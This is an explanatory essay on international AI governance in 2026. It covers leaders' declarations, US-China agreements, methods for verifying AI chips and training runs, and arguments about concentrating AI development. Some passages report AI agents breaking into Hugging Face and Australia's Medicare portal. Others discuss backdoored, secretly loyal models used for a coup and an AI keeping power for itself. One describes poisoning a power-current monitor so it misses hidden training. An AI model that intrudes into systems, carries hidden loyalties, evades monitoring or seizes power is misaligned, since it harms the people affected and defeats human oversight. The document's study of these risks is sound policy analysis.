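| Boldest idea | An international institution that can verify compliance | Shutdown mechanisms that also work during training | An agreement that includes both the United States and China |

Norway and Finland started the **Call for Control**. The official text, the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 signers from 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. A Finnish announcement, the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives the figure of 20 countries. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*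 (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission. This may be because Finland appears twice, but the list was also open to new signers.

The leaders ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed capability thresholds.

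A company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors, so the testing demand needs laws to enforce it. The signers could pass such laws at home, and some have significant leverage. The European Commission can already order a model withdrawn from the EU market. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Call does not commit any signer to use that leverage.

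Stanciuc points out that the missing states include several of the biggest AI powers. Britain stayed out even though its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted the absence of France, which held its own meeting seven weeks later.

**The Paris Call.** Emmanuel Macron's meeting brought companies and governments into one agreement. The number of signatories is again unclear, because two published lists differ. On November 9, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies.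 It omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and it is not clear why.

The wording also varies between versions. In the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signers want immediate results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification, the only item that would let outsiders check the other three.

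Under the Paris Call, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut models down. The shutdown promise covers training and internal use, so it applies to the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In this respect it is stronger than OpenAI's own framework. The promise does not cover published weights that others have downloaded.

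Other promises are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" them share warnings. Developers also agree to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. The United States has no binding national standard for frontier models, so this promise adds little to what OpenAI and Anthropic must do at home.

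*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak. It contains no shared risk limits. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign. Only five states have signed both the declaration and the Call for Control: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Australia and Singapore backed the Call for Control but are not on either published list for Paris.

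**The Manchester Compact.** Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. After the Paris meeting, it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. There is no agreed text yet.

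The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China, India, Japan and the EU, but it usually decides by consensus, which makes agreement difficult. Donald Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Burnham may have to choose between a text weak enough for Trump to accept and a stronger one without the United States. The other G20 members set a precedent for the second option in 2025, when they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States boycotted the summit.

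### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI since 2024. Some of their agreements are in writing, while others are known only from what officials said afterwards.

| Meeting | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate statements about an exchange of views, with no agreement | |
| Lima, November 2024 | Both sides: people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
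| Washington, September 2026 | Both sides: a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents | |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's account: the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Trump: some "joint guardrails" are needed. Bessent: humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The Geneva meeting, under the Biden administration, was supposed to be the first of several, but the two sides did not announce a second. The Lima statement was narrow but clear, and both governments published it.

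Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the most practical results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The American account matches China's in substance but uses a different name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) notes that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's English-language list uses "AI" throughout. The difference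 hardly matters for a hotline, but it would matter in a treaty, which has to define the systems it covers.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts told reporters that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That seems fair, since an incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing took it for an attack by the US government.

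For the channel to work in such a case, officials would need to know what counts as an incident, how soon to report it and who will answer. The published summary does not specify any of this. Even an existing line can fail in a crisis, as it did when China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The US government would also have to learn of the incident first, and it has no general law requiring developers to report one.

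The November meeting in Shenzhen added broader but less certain commitments. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump rejected global AI regulation there while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump mentioned guardrails but gave no details. It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange planned for that month.

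The military commitment comes from a CNBC interview the day after the meeting, in which Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the commitment would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

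The Shenzhen commitment covers far more weapons than the Lima one but is much weaker evidence of a shared policy. If Bessent's description is accurate and Trump means it literally, the Pentagon would have to tighten its directive on autonomous weapons, because the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon has not announced a plan to do so. The same month, American diplomats in Geneva helped block a mandate to negotiate binding limits on autonomous weapons.

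Neither meeting settled the dispute over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that ties looked warm in Shenzhen, but the countries still disagreed about AI chips and export controls. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American restrictions on AI chips to test the truce. A government that thinks its rival is trying to hold back its AI industry has less reason to reveal incidents that expose its models' weaknesses.

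### Whether two countries should go first

The best argument for a deal between the United States and China is that wider agreements can achieve little without one. The two countries host about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. If every other state agreed to limit the training of frontier models, the leading developers could still train them at home. Neither power is likely to accept limits that leave the other free to continue.

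Deals between rivals have helped bring about wider agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1967, and other states could sign the finished treaty the next year. A joint American and Chinese announcement on climate change in November 2014 helped make possible the Paris Agreement of December 2015.

The nuclear treaty also shows why other countries might worry about an AI deal between the United States and China. The treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while the other parties promised not to acquire any. Such a deal could similarly protect the two countries' lead in AI, or cover only the dangers they pose to each other. The September channel would not have helped Australia when an American company's agent broke into its Medicare portal, because the channel connects only Washington and Beijing.

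The two governments also seem to want different things from their talks. Trump has accepted a dialogue with China while rejecting global rules, so his administration seems to treat the bilateral talks as a substitute for wider ones. Xi has called for broader cooperation and proposed an organization to host it. China supports international bodies but has not yet opened its own developers to inspection.

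Without American or Chinese consent, other countries can still require incident reports and independent tests from companies that want to sell in their markets. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants each state to license AI systems, make companies and executives liable for serious harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A developer might respond by leaving a small country, but it would be much more reluctant to leave the EU.

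Limits on training are different, because a company can train a model in one country and never sell it in another. Such limits probably require an agreement between the United States and China, but that would not be enough if developers could move their training to other countries. A more modest start would be a shared definition of an AI incident. The two countries need one to operate their channel, and if they published it, Britain could offer it to the rest of the G20 in 2027.

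## Why international bodies have so little control

No international body can order a developer to stop a training run, and none can send inspectors into a data center without the host government's permission. The usual explanation, that states must consent to be bound, is incomplete, because dozens of states have agreed to let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants.

### Consent, chips, knowledge and rival forums

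A treaty binds only the states that join it, and they can usually leave. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced days later that it was leaving the non-proliferation treaty. No state had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention a year after it opened for signature. There is solid evidence that the need for states' consent limits international bodies, but it doesn't explain much about why they have so little control over AI, because every strong international body had to overcome the same obstacle.

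The United States and China host about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so an international body would lack control over much of it if either country refused to join. Other countries have some leverage over the supply of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the supply depends on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and the only three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. Two of the three are South Korean. But Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense, and none has used this leverage to restrain an American developer.

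Private firms also hold most of the knowledge that a regulator would need. OpenAI, for example, knew about the Medicare intrusion for at least four weeks before any government did. International bodies normally reach firms only through governments, and the wording of the Global Digital Compact reflects this. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) observes that states committed themselves to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

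States that dislike one forum can go to another or start their own. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) reviews research that covered more than a hundred institutions dealing with AI. Most were in Europe, many did similar work, and none had authority over the rest. Some commentators see China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as part of an effort to promote rules that emphasize state sovereignty. Competing forums can also benefit by trying different approaches and learning from each other. Having so many forums is probably a minor cause of their weakness, because merging them into one would not make the American or Chinese government join it.

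### Do states lack the power or the wish?

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, argues that state authority "no longer maps neatly" onto the kinds of power that matter most in AI. Governments still set the rules for markets and can cut off supplies such as advanced chips. But companies decide what to build, how fast to build it, which safeguards to use and when to release it.

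The rival view is that strong states could control these companies but would rather use them. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that governments often gain more from relying on powerful corporations than from constraining them. Reis uses the internet as a precedent, drawing on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. The United States could have regulated the internet with other states, but preferred to leave it to private companies and use their reach to increase its own power. If AI is similar, the American and Chinese governments have a reason to keep international bodies weak, because a strong one would restrain companies that add to their power.

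For the leading states, the record fits the rival view better than the view that states have lost power. If they had lost it, a government that tried to stop a frontier developer would often fail. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department needed only a letter and ninety minutes' notice to get Anthropic's two best models taken offline. The Trump administration has also rejected global rules outright, rather than accepting them and being unable to enforce them.

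Chesterman's account fits the other states better, since few host a frontier developer they could give orders to. It also explains why even Washington, which can shut down a model, depends heavily on the model's developer to know whether it should. Chesterman accepts that some states are still powerful and cites American controls on chip exports. He adds that this power depends on who is in office, because one administration adopted controls on model weights and the next dropped them.

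Reis doubts that governments will do enough and looks to AI researchers and engineers instead. Employees have had some success. In 2018, for example, Google's staff pressured the company into leaving a Pentagon project. But employees aren't accountable to voters, and at OpenAI in 2023 they used their leverage to bring back a chief executive.

### When a promise to hold back is worth keeping

The remaining cause is that governments find it hard to check whether others are complying. Even a government that prefers mutual restraint may refuse to agree to it if a rival could cheat for years before anyone noticed.

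A simple repeated game shows how much a delay in detecting violations matters. Suppose two countries have agreed to limit training. In each period, each country gets R if both keep the limit and P if both race. A country that secretly breaks the limit while the other keeps it gets T per period until the other finds out, which takes L periods. Both race from then on. Let d be the weight each country puts on the next period relative to the current one. If d = 0.8, a benefit next period is worth 80% of the same benefit now.

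Keeping the limit forever is worth R / (1 − d). Cheating brings T for L periods and P afterwards, which is worth:

[T × (1 − d^L) + P × d^L] / (1 − d)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if:

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

For example, let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.8. The right-hand side is then 2/4, or 0.5.

| Periods before detection (L) | d^L | Value of cheating | Value of restraint | Does restraint hold? |
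|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 9.0 | 15 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.64 | 12.2 | 15 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.512 | 14.8 | 15 | Yes, barely |
| 4 | 0.410 | 16.8 | 15 | No |

With three-month periods, an agreement would survive if inspectors took nine months to catch a cheater, but not if they took a year.

These numbers are invented, and the game is simplified. It assumes that both countries have the same constant payoffs, that the game has no known end, that cheating is always detected after exactly L periods, that there are no false alarms, and that one violation ends the agreement for good. The assumption of constant payoffs is the most doubtful. If a country could use its secret lead to stay ahead permanently, it would never fall back to P, and the threat of a renewed race would not deter it. Even a somewhat larger temporary gain makes restraint fragile. With T = 7, restraint holds only if the other side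 detects cheating after a single period.

Governments could also come to fear a race more. If they expected mutual racing to have a payoff of -5 per period instead of 1, restraint would hold even when detection took seven periods. This is one way to understand Chesterman's claim that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The United Nations followed the Second World War, and the nuclear agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chesterman acknowledges that states sometimes act quickly without a catastrophe on that scale, as they did in 1987 when they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

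### What other agencies can inspect, refuse or report

Proposals for an international AI body often borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). These three organizations have very different powers.

| | IAEA | ICAO | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspect | Declared nuclear material and sites, and further places in states that accept an extra protocol | Governments' systems for supervising aviation | Nothing |
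| Can refuse | Its own technical help | Nothing directly, but its members can refuse flights | Nothing |
| Can report | Violations, to the UN Security Council | Serious safety concerns, to other states and the public | The state of climate science |
| What makes it work | Bombs need rare materials that inspectors can measure | Airlines need permission to land abroad | Scientists can measure the climate themselves |
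| Does AI share this? | Partly: advanced chips are scarce, but their use is hard to see | Partly: developers want foreign customers, but can train at home | Hardly: companies hold much of the evidence |

The IAEA has the strongest powers of the three. Its methods include accounting for nuclear material, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But it can't shut down a nuclear program. If its board finds a violation, it reports the state to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

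Like nuclear material, advanced AI chips have few producers. But *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) notes that computing power has far more ordinary uses than the material for a nuclear bomb. Most nuclear power plants use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while a weapon typically needs about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. The same chips, however, can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

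The International Atomic Energy Agency had an easier political task than an AI agency would. Its compulsory inspections apply to states that promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognized nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers from the start, because they have most of the data centers.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets aviation standards, but a government can opt out of one by giving notice. ICAO audits how well governments supervise aviation, and other states decide how to respond to the findings. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights after a 2015 audit found serious safety concerns in Thailand. A similar arrangement could work for AI products, since the EU can already order a model off its market. It would have much less effect on training,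 because a developer doesn't need foreign permission to build a model at home and use it there.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change only assesses published research, and governments approve the summary of each report line by line. The experts on the UN's AI panel settle their text among themselves. But they can observe a training run only if the developer lets them, whereas climate scientists can measure temperatures without an oil company's permission.

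### What inspectors could check now

To enforce a limit on AI training, inspectors would have to know where all the chips are, including any that a country has hidden, and check what the declared ones are being used for.

The most advanced work on locating chips comes from American efforts to stop smuggling. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which answers with a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip should be no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. They estimate that the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for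 Nvidia. The method can't follow chips in transit, because they have to be installed and online to answer. A smuggler could also distort the delays or take over one of the servers.

The industry has sent mixed signals about whether chip tracking would work at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in a proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but it is developing tracking software for its newer Blackwell chips.

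In November, senators were considering the act and two other chip bills for the annual defense bill. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But a tracking system that Congress imposes on Chinese buyers is a poor basis for one that countries share. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips.

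Physical inspection needs no new technology, but people can stage what an inspector sees. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the defendants allegedly filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines run. Another option is to pick chips at random and require the owner to bring them to a nearby US embassy within a day or two.

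Inspectors who visit only declared sites miss whatever a state doesn't declare. The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared facilities in the 1980s and failed to detect its secret weapons program. It has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the inspected state has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

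How easily satellites could find a hidden data center depends mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what an observer would see from outside:

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Outward signs |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts of power use, with unusually large cooling equipment for the building |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | Equipment that fits in a 12-meter container, with nothing distinctive outside |

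Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can find most sites with more than about 10,000 chips if nobody is trying to hide them, but warn that this figure rests on a single study. That study's image classifier found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A state that deliberately hid a site might conceal more than 10,000 chips there. Sales records help set an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company, and Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable too. That would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

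Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether anyone is using them for forbidden training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. A program learned the pattern of current during permitted work and raised an alarm when the current differed from it. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

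Kimpson also found a serious weakness: if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the reference recording, the monitor can learn to accept training as normal. In one test, adding 18 short samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work was enough to hide one form of training completely. The monitor raised no alarms, so inspectors would not have known it had stopped working.

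A power meter for a whole data center would be easier to install. Training on many chips alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes power use rise and fall regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated data centers. The best disguise tested still failed 87% of the time over a day, and in small experiments it required roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model. Nobody has yet repeated the test at a real data center. The study's daily false alarm rate was 0.1%, so an agency watching 1,000 sites could expect about one false alarm a day.

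Cankaya and colleagues propose recording what enters and leaves a data center instead. Their device would make a short digital fingerprint of all the data, and the operator would keep the originals. Inspectors could later demand a random sample, check it against the fingerprints, and have a secure facility rerun the work. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of exposing it, however many records there were. Both sides could watch the fingerprints being sent, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. The design aims to stop an operator from getting the results of secret training out over the network, but it doesn't prevent the training itself. So far it exists only as a specification.

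Inspectors could quickly catch cheating on chips they already monitor, but they might take years to find a hidden site. In the game, the slowest of these checks limits how stable an agreement can be.

### How better algorithms shrink the target

As algorithms become more efficient, small, hidden sites can train more capable models. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about a month for a training run of 10^25 operations. Satellite images would probably reveal a site that size. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, then in about four and a half years 1,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in a month, in a building that could be mistaken for a supermarket from outside.

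An agency could respond by lowering the legal limit, but that would make more ordinary computing illegal or subject to inspection without making small sites easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals would start outright bans anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, would be legal under the loosest limit but use about 500 times the operations allowed under the strictest.

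Some advocates therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world. But researchers often need far more compute to test whether a promising idea works at scale, and those tests would be easier to detect.

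Scher lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, including rewards for whistleblowers, AI review of companies' code, and lie detectors. Some have good precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that making the forbidden research a crime would cut it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Such a law would also punish people for developing and sharing ideas, which many democracies would find much harder to accept than a limit on data centers.

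### An inspection agency or a joint laboratory

The most detailed proposals would combine these checks in one agency. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre suggests that the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories start an agency modeled on the IAEA. Owners of large amounts of compute would report their use to the agency, and members would make its compute limits legally binding. Countries that refused to join would lose access to advanced chips. Unlike the IAEA, which has never had the power to change the rules, the agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

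A stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), would move AI chips into monitored facilities, give inspectors physical access to them, and restrict research. States could respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans.

Either agency would close the information gap that Chesterman describes, because inspectors could see what companies now keep to themselves. Neither plan gives the leading states an obvious reason to join. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about agreements that chips would enforce, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They write that states that expect to benefit from getting ahead would give up a great deal by guaranteeing a balance of power. A powerful inspectorate could also abuse its access, for instance by passing one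 country's designs to another.

A narrower agency looks more achievable. It could count the chips at large declared data centers and collect incident reports without limiting training. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) suggests that technically capable middle powers could act as certifiers when the great powers can't verify each other's claims. Singapore or Switzerland, for example, might supply inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing would admit. Such an agency could not stop a dangerous training run, but it could give governments practice with inspections before they had to rely on them.

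The other common proposal is a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics center. The first difficulty is money. CERN's budget is roughly $1.5 billion a year, and Anthropic spent more than six times that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Chesterman recalls that when UN members discussed AI at their 2024 summit, there was "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious new institutions.

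In the boldest version, the joint laboratory would be the only place allowed to train the most powerful models. That would end the race between its members, but the arrangement would still need all the inspections described above to make sure that nobody trained such models elsewhere. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946, when it called for an international authority to control all dangerous uses of the technology. The Soviet Union refused, and states created the IAEA eleven years later with a much narrower role.

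American and Chinese scientists already share one large project, the ITER fusion reactor in France, which has survived the rivalry between their governments but is many years behind schedule. Fusion is easier to share because nobody expects to profit from ITER's results soon, whereas a frontier model is valuable as soon as its training ends.

A joint laboratory that developed verification equipment would avoid much of this problem, since both countries would benefit from a meter that neither could fake. It would also be far cheaper. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

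## Arguments for and against leaving AI to a few deciders

A joint laboratory with a monopoly on training would leave decisions about AI to even fewer deciders than today. People who argue about whether that would be safer often mix up three questions: how many developers there should be, whether companies or governments should decide, and how widely developers should share their models.

The number of frontier AI developers doesn't determine who runs them or who can use their models. If Congress merged all American frontier developers into a single project, the government could run it or hire a company to do so. Either way, the project could reserve its best model for a few officials, or let dozens of companies adapt the model and sell it to the public. Even with strong competitors in 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the general public.

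### The case for fewer developers

One argument for having fewer developers is about agreeing to slow down:

1. A slowdown works only if every frontier developer joins it.
2. A small group is more likely to agree than a large one.
3. A slowdown would therefore be easier to arrange with fewer developers.

Simple arithmetic gives the second premise some support. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping a promise to slow down, the chance that all of them keep it is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten.

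The second premise is still the weakest, because the number of companies may not be the main obstacle. Only a handful are at the frontier now, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how hard they find it to coordinate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather everyone slowed down but fears being the only one to do it. This can happen with two companies as easily as with ten. Merging the American developers would also leave out China, which might merge its own developers and speed up, according to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from the research nonprofit Forethought. A law that applied to every American developer could slow them all down without merging them.

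Another argument for having fewer developers is that dangerous models would be better protected from theft. Thieves could do great harm with the weights of such a model, and every developer that has one gives them another target. A single large project could also afford better security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports part of this argument. It ranks a national project as the most secure option, a US-led project with allies next, and private companies last.

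The argument that a single AI project would be easier to protect from theft assumes that thieves would not try harder. Forethought thinks a single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and that a big enough one could have more people and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. A single project would probably do more to stop criminals than to stop China, which has both the skill and the motive to keep trying. The government could instead require strong security at several companies.

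Supporters of concentration add that a state could supervise a few developers more easily. Officials who understand frontier models are scarce, so with fewer developers each would get more of their attention, which should protect the public better. That last step is doubtful, because a government that relied on one project for all its advanced AI would find it harder to supervise that project independently. With only one developer, it also couldn't check the project's claims by comparing its model with a competitor's. Anthropic made that kind of comparison in June 2026, when it disputed the case against Fable 5 by pointing out that a competitor's model could do the same work.

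### Uncorrected errors and people without a say

Critics of concentration worry that if a concentrated industry shuts outsiders out, more of its mistakes will go uncorrected, because outsiders often notice what insiders miss. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes that "safety is error correction" and credits progress in medicine and aviation to talented people who could openly challenge assumptions.

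The aviation example also shows where the argument is weakest, because a concentrated industry can still give outsiders access, and that access seems to matter more than the number of manufacturers. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, yet flying is very safe, partly because independent investigators study crashes and publish their findings. When American regulators left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing, two of the planes crashed and 346 people died.

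Konwinski describes an episode that fits this reading. Anthropic had a policy that could worsen its product's answers, without notice, for users who seemed to be training competing models. Researchers got the company to reverse course by criticizing the policy, which they could do only because they knew about it. But society may not get to learn from the worst AI failures the way aviation learned from crashes.

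The complaint that those affected have no say rests on a principle about fairness:

1. People should have some say in decisions that greatly affect their lives.
2. Frontier developers make such decisions.
3. Most of the people affected cannot influence those decisions.
4. It is therefore unfair to leave the decisions to a few developers.

The third premise is less convincing for Americans, who elect a Congress that could regulate developers, than for everyone else. Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion does not mean that there should be more developers. Fifty companies would give customers more choice, but would not help someone who lost a job to AI or lived next to a data center. Courts can protect local people however many developers there are. Marciniak gives an example from Chile, where the Second Environmental Court required an assessment of a planned data center in Cerrillos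 to consider the effects of climate change. Marciniak also wants workers to have a say in how their employers use AI, through consultation and collective bargaining.

### How AI could help someone seize power

The most serious argument against concentration comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The argument is about future AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy.

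1. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work.
3. A few people with sole control of such AI could therefore seize power without much human support.
4. No small group should have sole control of it.

Forethought describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A president could fill the army and civil service with AI that openly obeys one person. A developer's chief executive could build AI with a hidden loyalty. Or a few people could keep the best hacking and planning tools to themselves and use them against everyone else.

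An AI company's chief executive could use models with a hidden loyalty to stage a coup. The executive could replace the company's engineers with obedient AI and order it to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. That model would build the same loyalty into its successors. Years later, the military could buy robots that run on one of them. The robots would pass every security test, then obey the executive when given an order. The executive would not need to control the whole army. Some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

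The third premise is the weakest, because it requires other people to miss what is happening or be unable to stop it. Today's AI is not capable enough for any of these plans, and Forethought acknowledges that the deception people can currently train into a model is basic and easy to discover. Detection may improve as quickly as concealment, but that is less likely if one developer is far ahead, because outside auditors would then have weaker tools than the people they were checking. The worry about chief executives also makes founder control matter more, since founder control makes some of them very hard to remove.

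Spreading AI more widely would not remove the danger. A forum essay, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, argues that as hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos reach more developers and eventually open models, a smaller group could disrupt important systems at a critical moment. Forethought therefore recommends sharing some abilities more widely than others. Help with strategy should usually be widely available. Hacking tools should go first to people who secure critical systems, and several government bodies should oversee military research. On this view, access is most dangerous when exactly one person or group has it.

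People who worry more about AI seizing power for itself also have a reason to guard against coups. A reader of the forum version, *AI-enabled coups*, pointed out that a plotter would have to trust the AI to take power and could not easily use other people to control it. An AI with goals of its own could then keep the power it was supposed to hand over.

### One national project

Whether to concentrate AI development became a more practical question in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says the government might not have to nationalize any company, because it could perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts. But the paper warns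 that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

Other countries might also fear that the United States would use a national project against them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, they could respond by racing or threatening conflict. The paper proposes a partnership between allied governments and companies instead of a national project.

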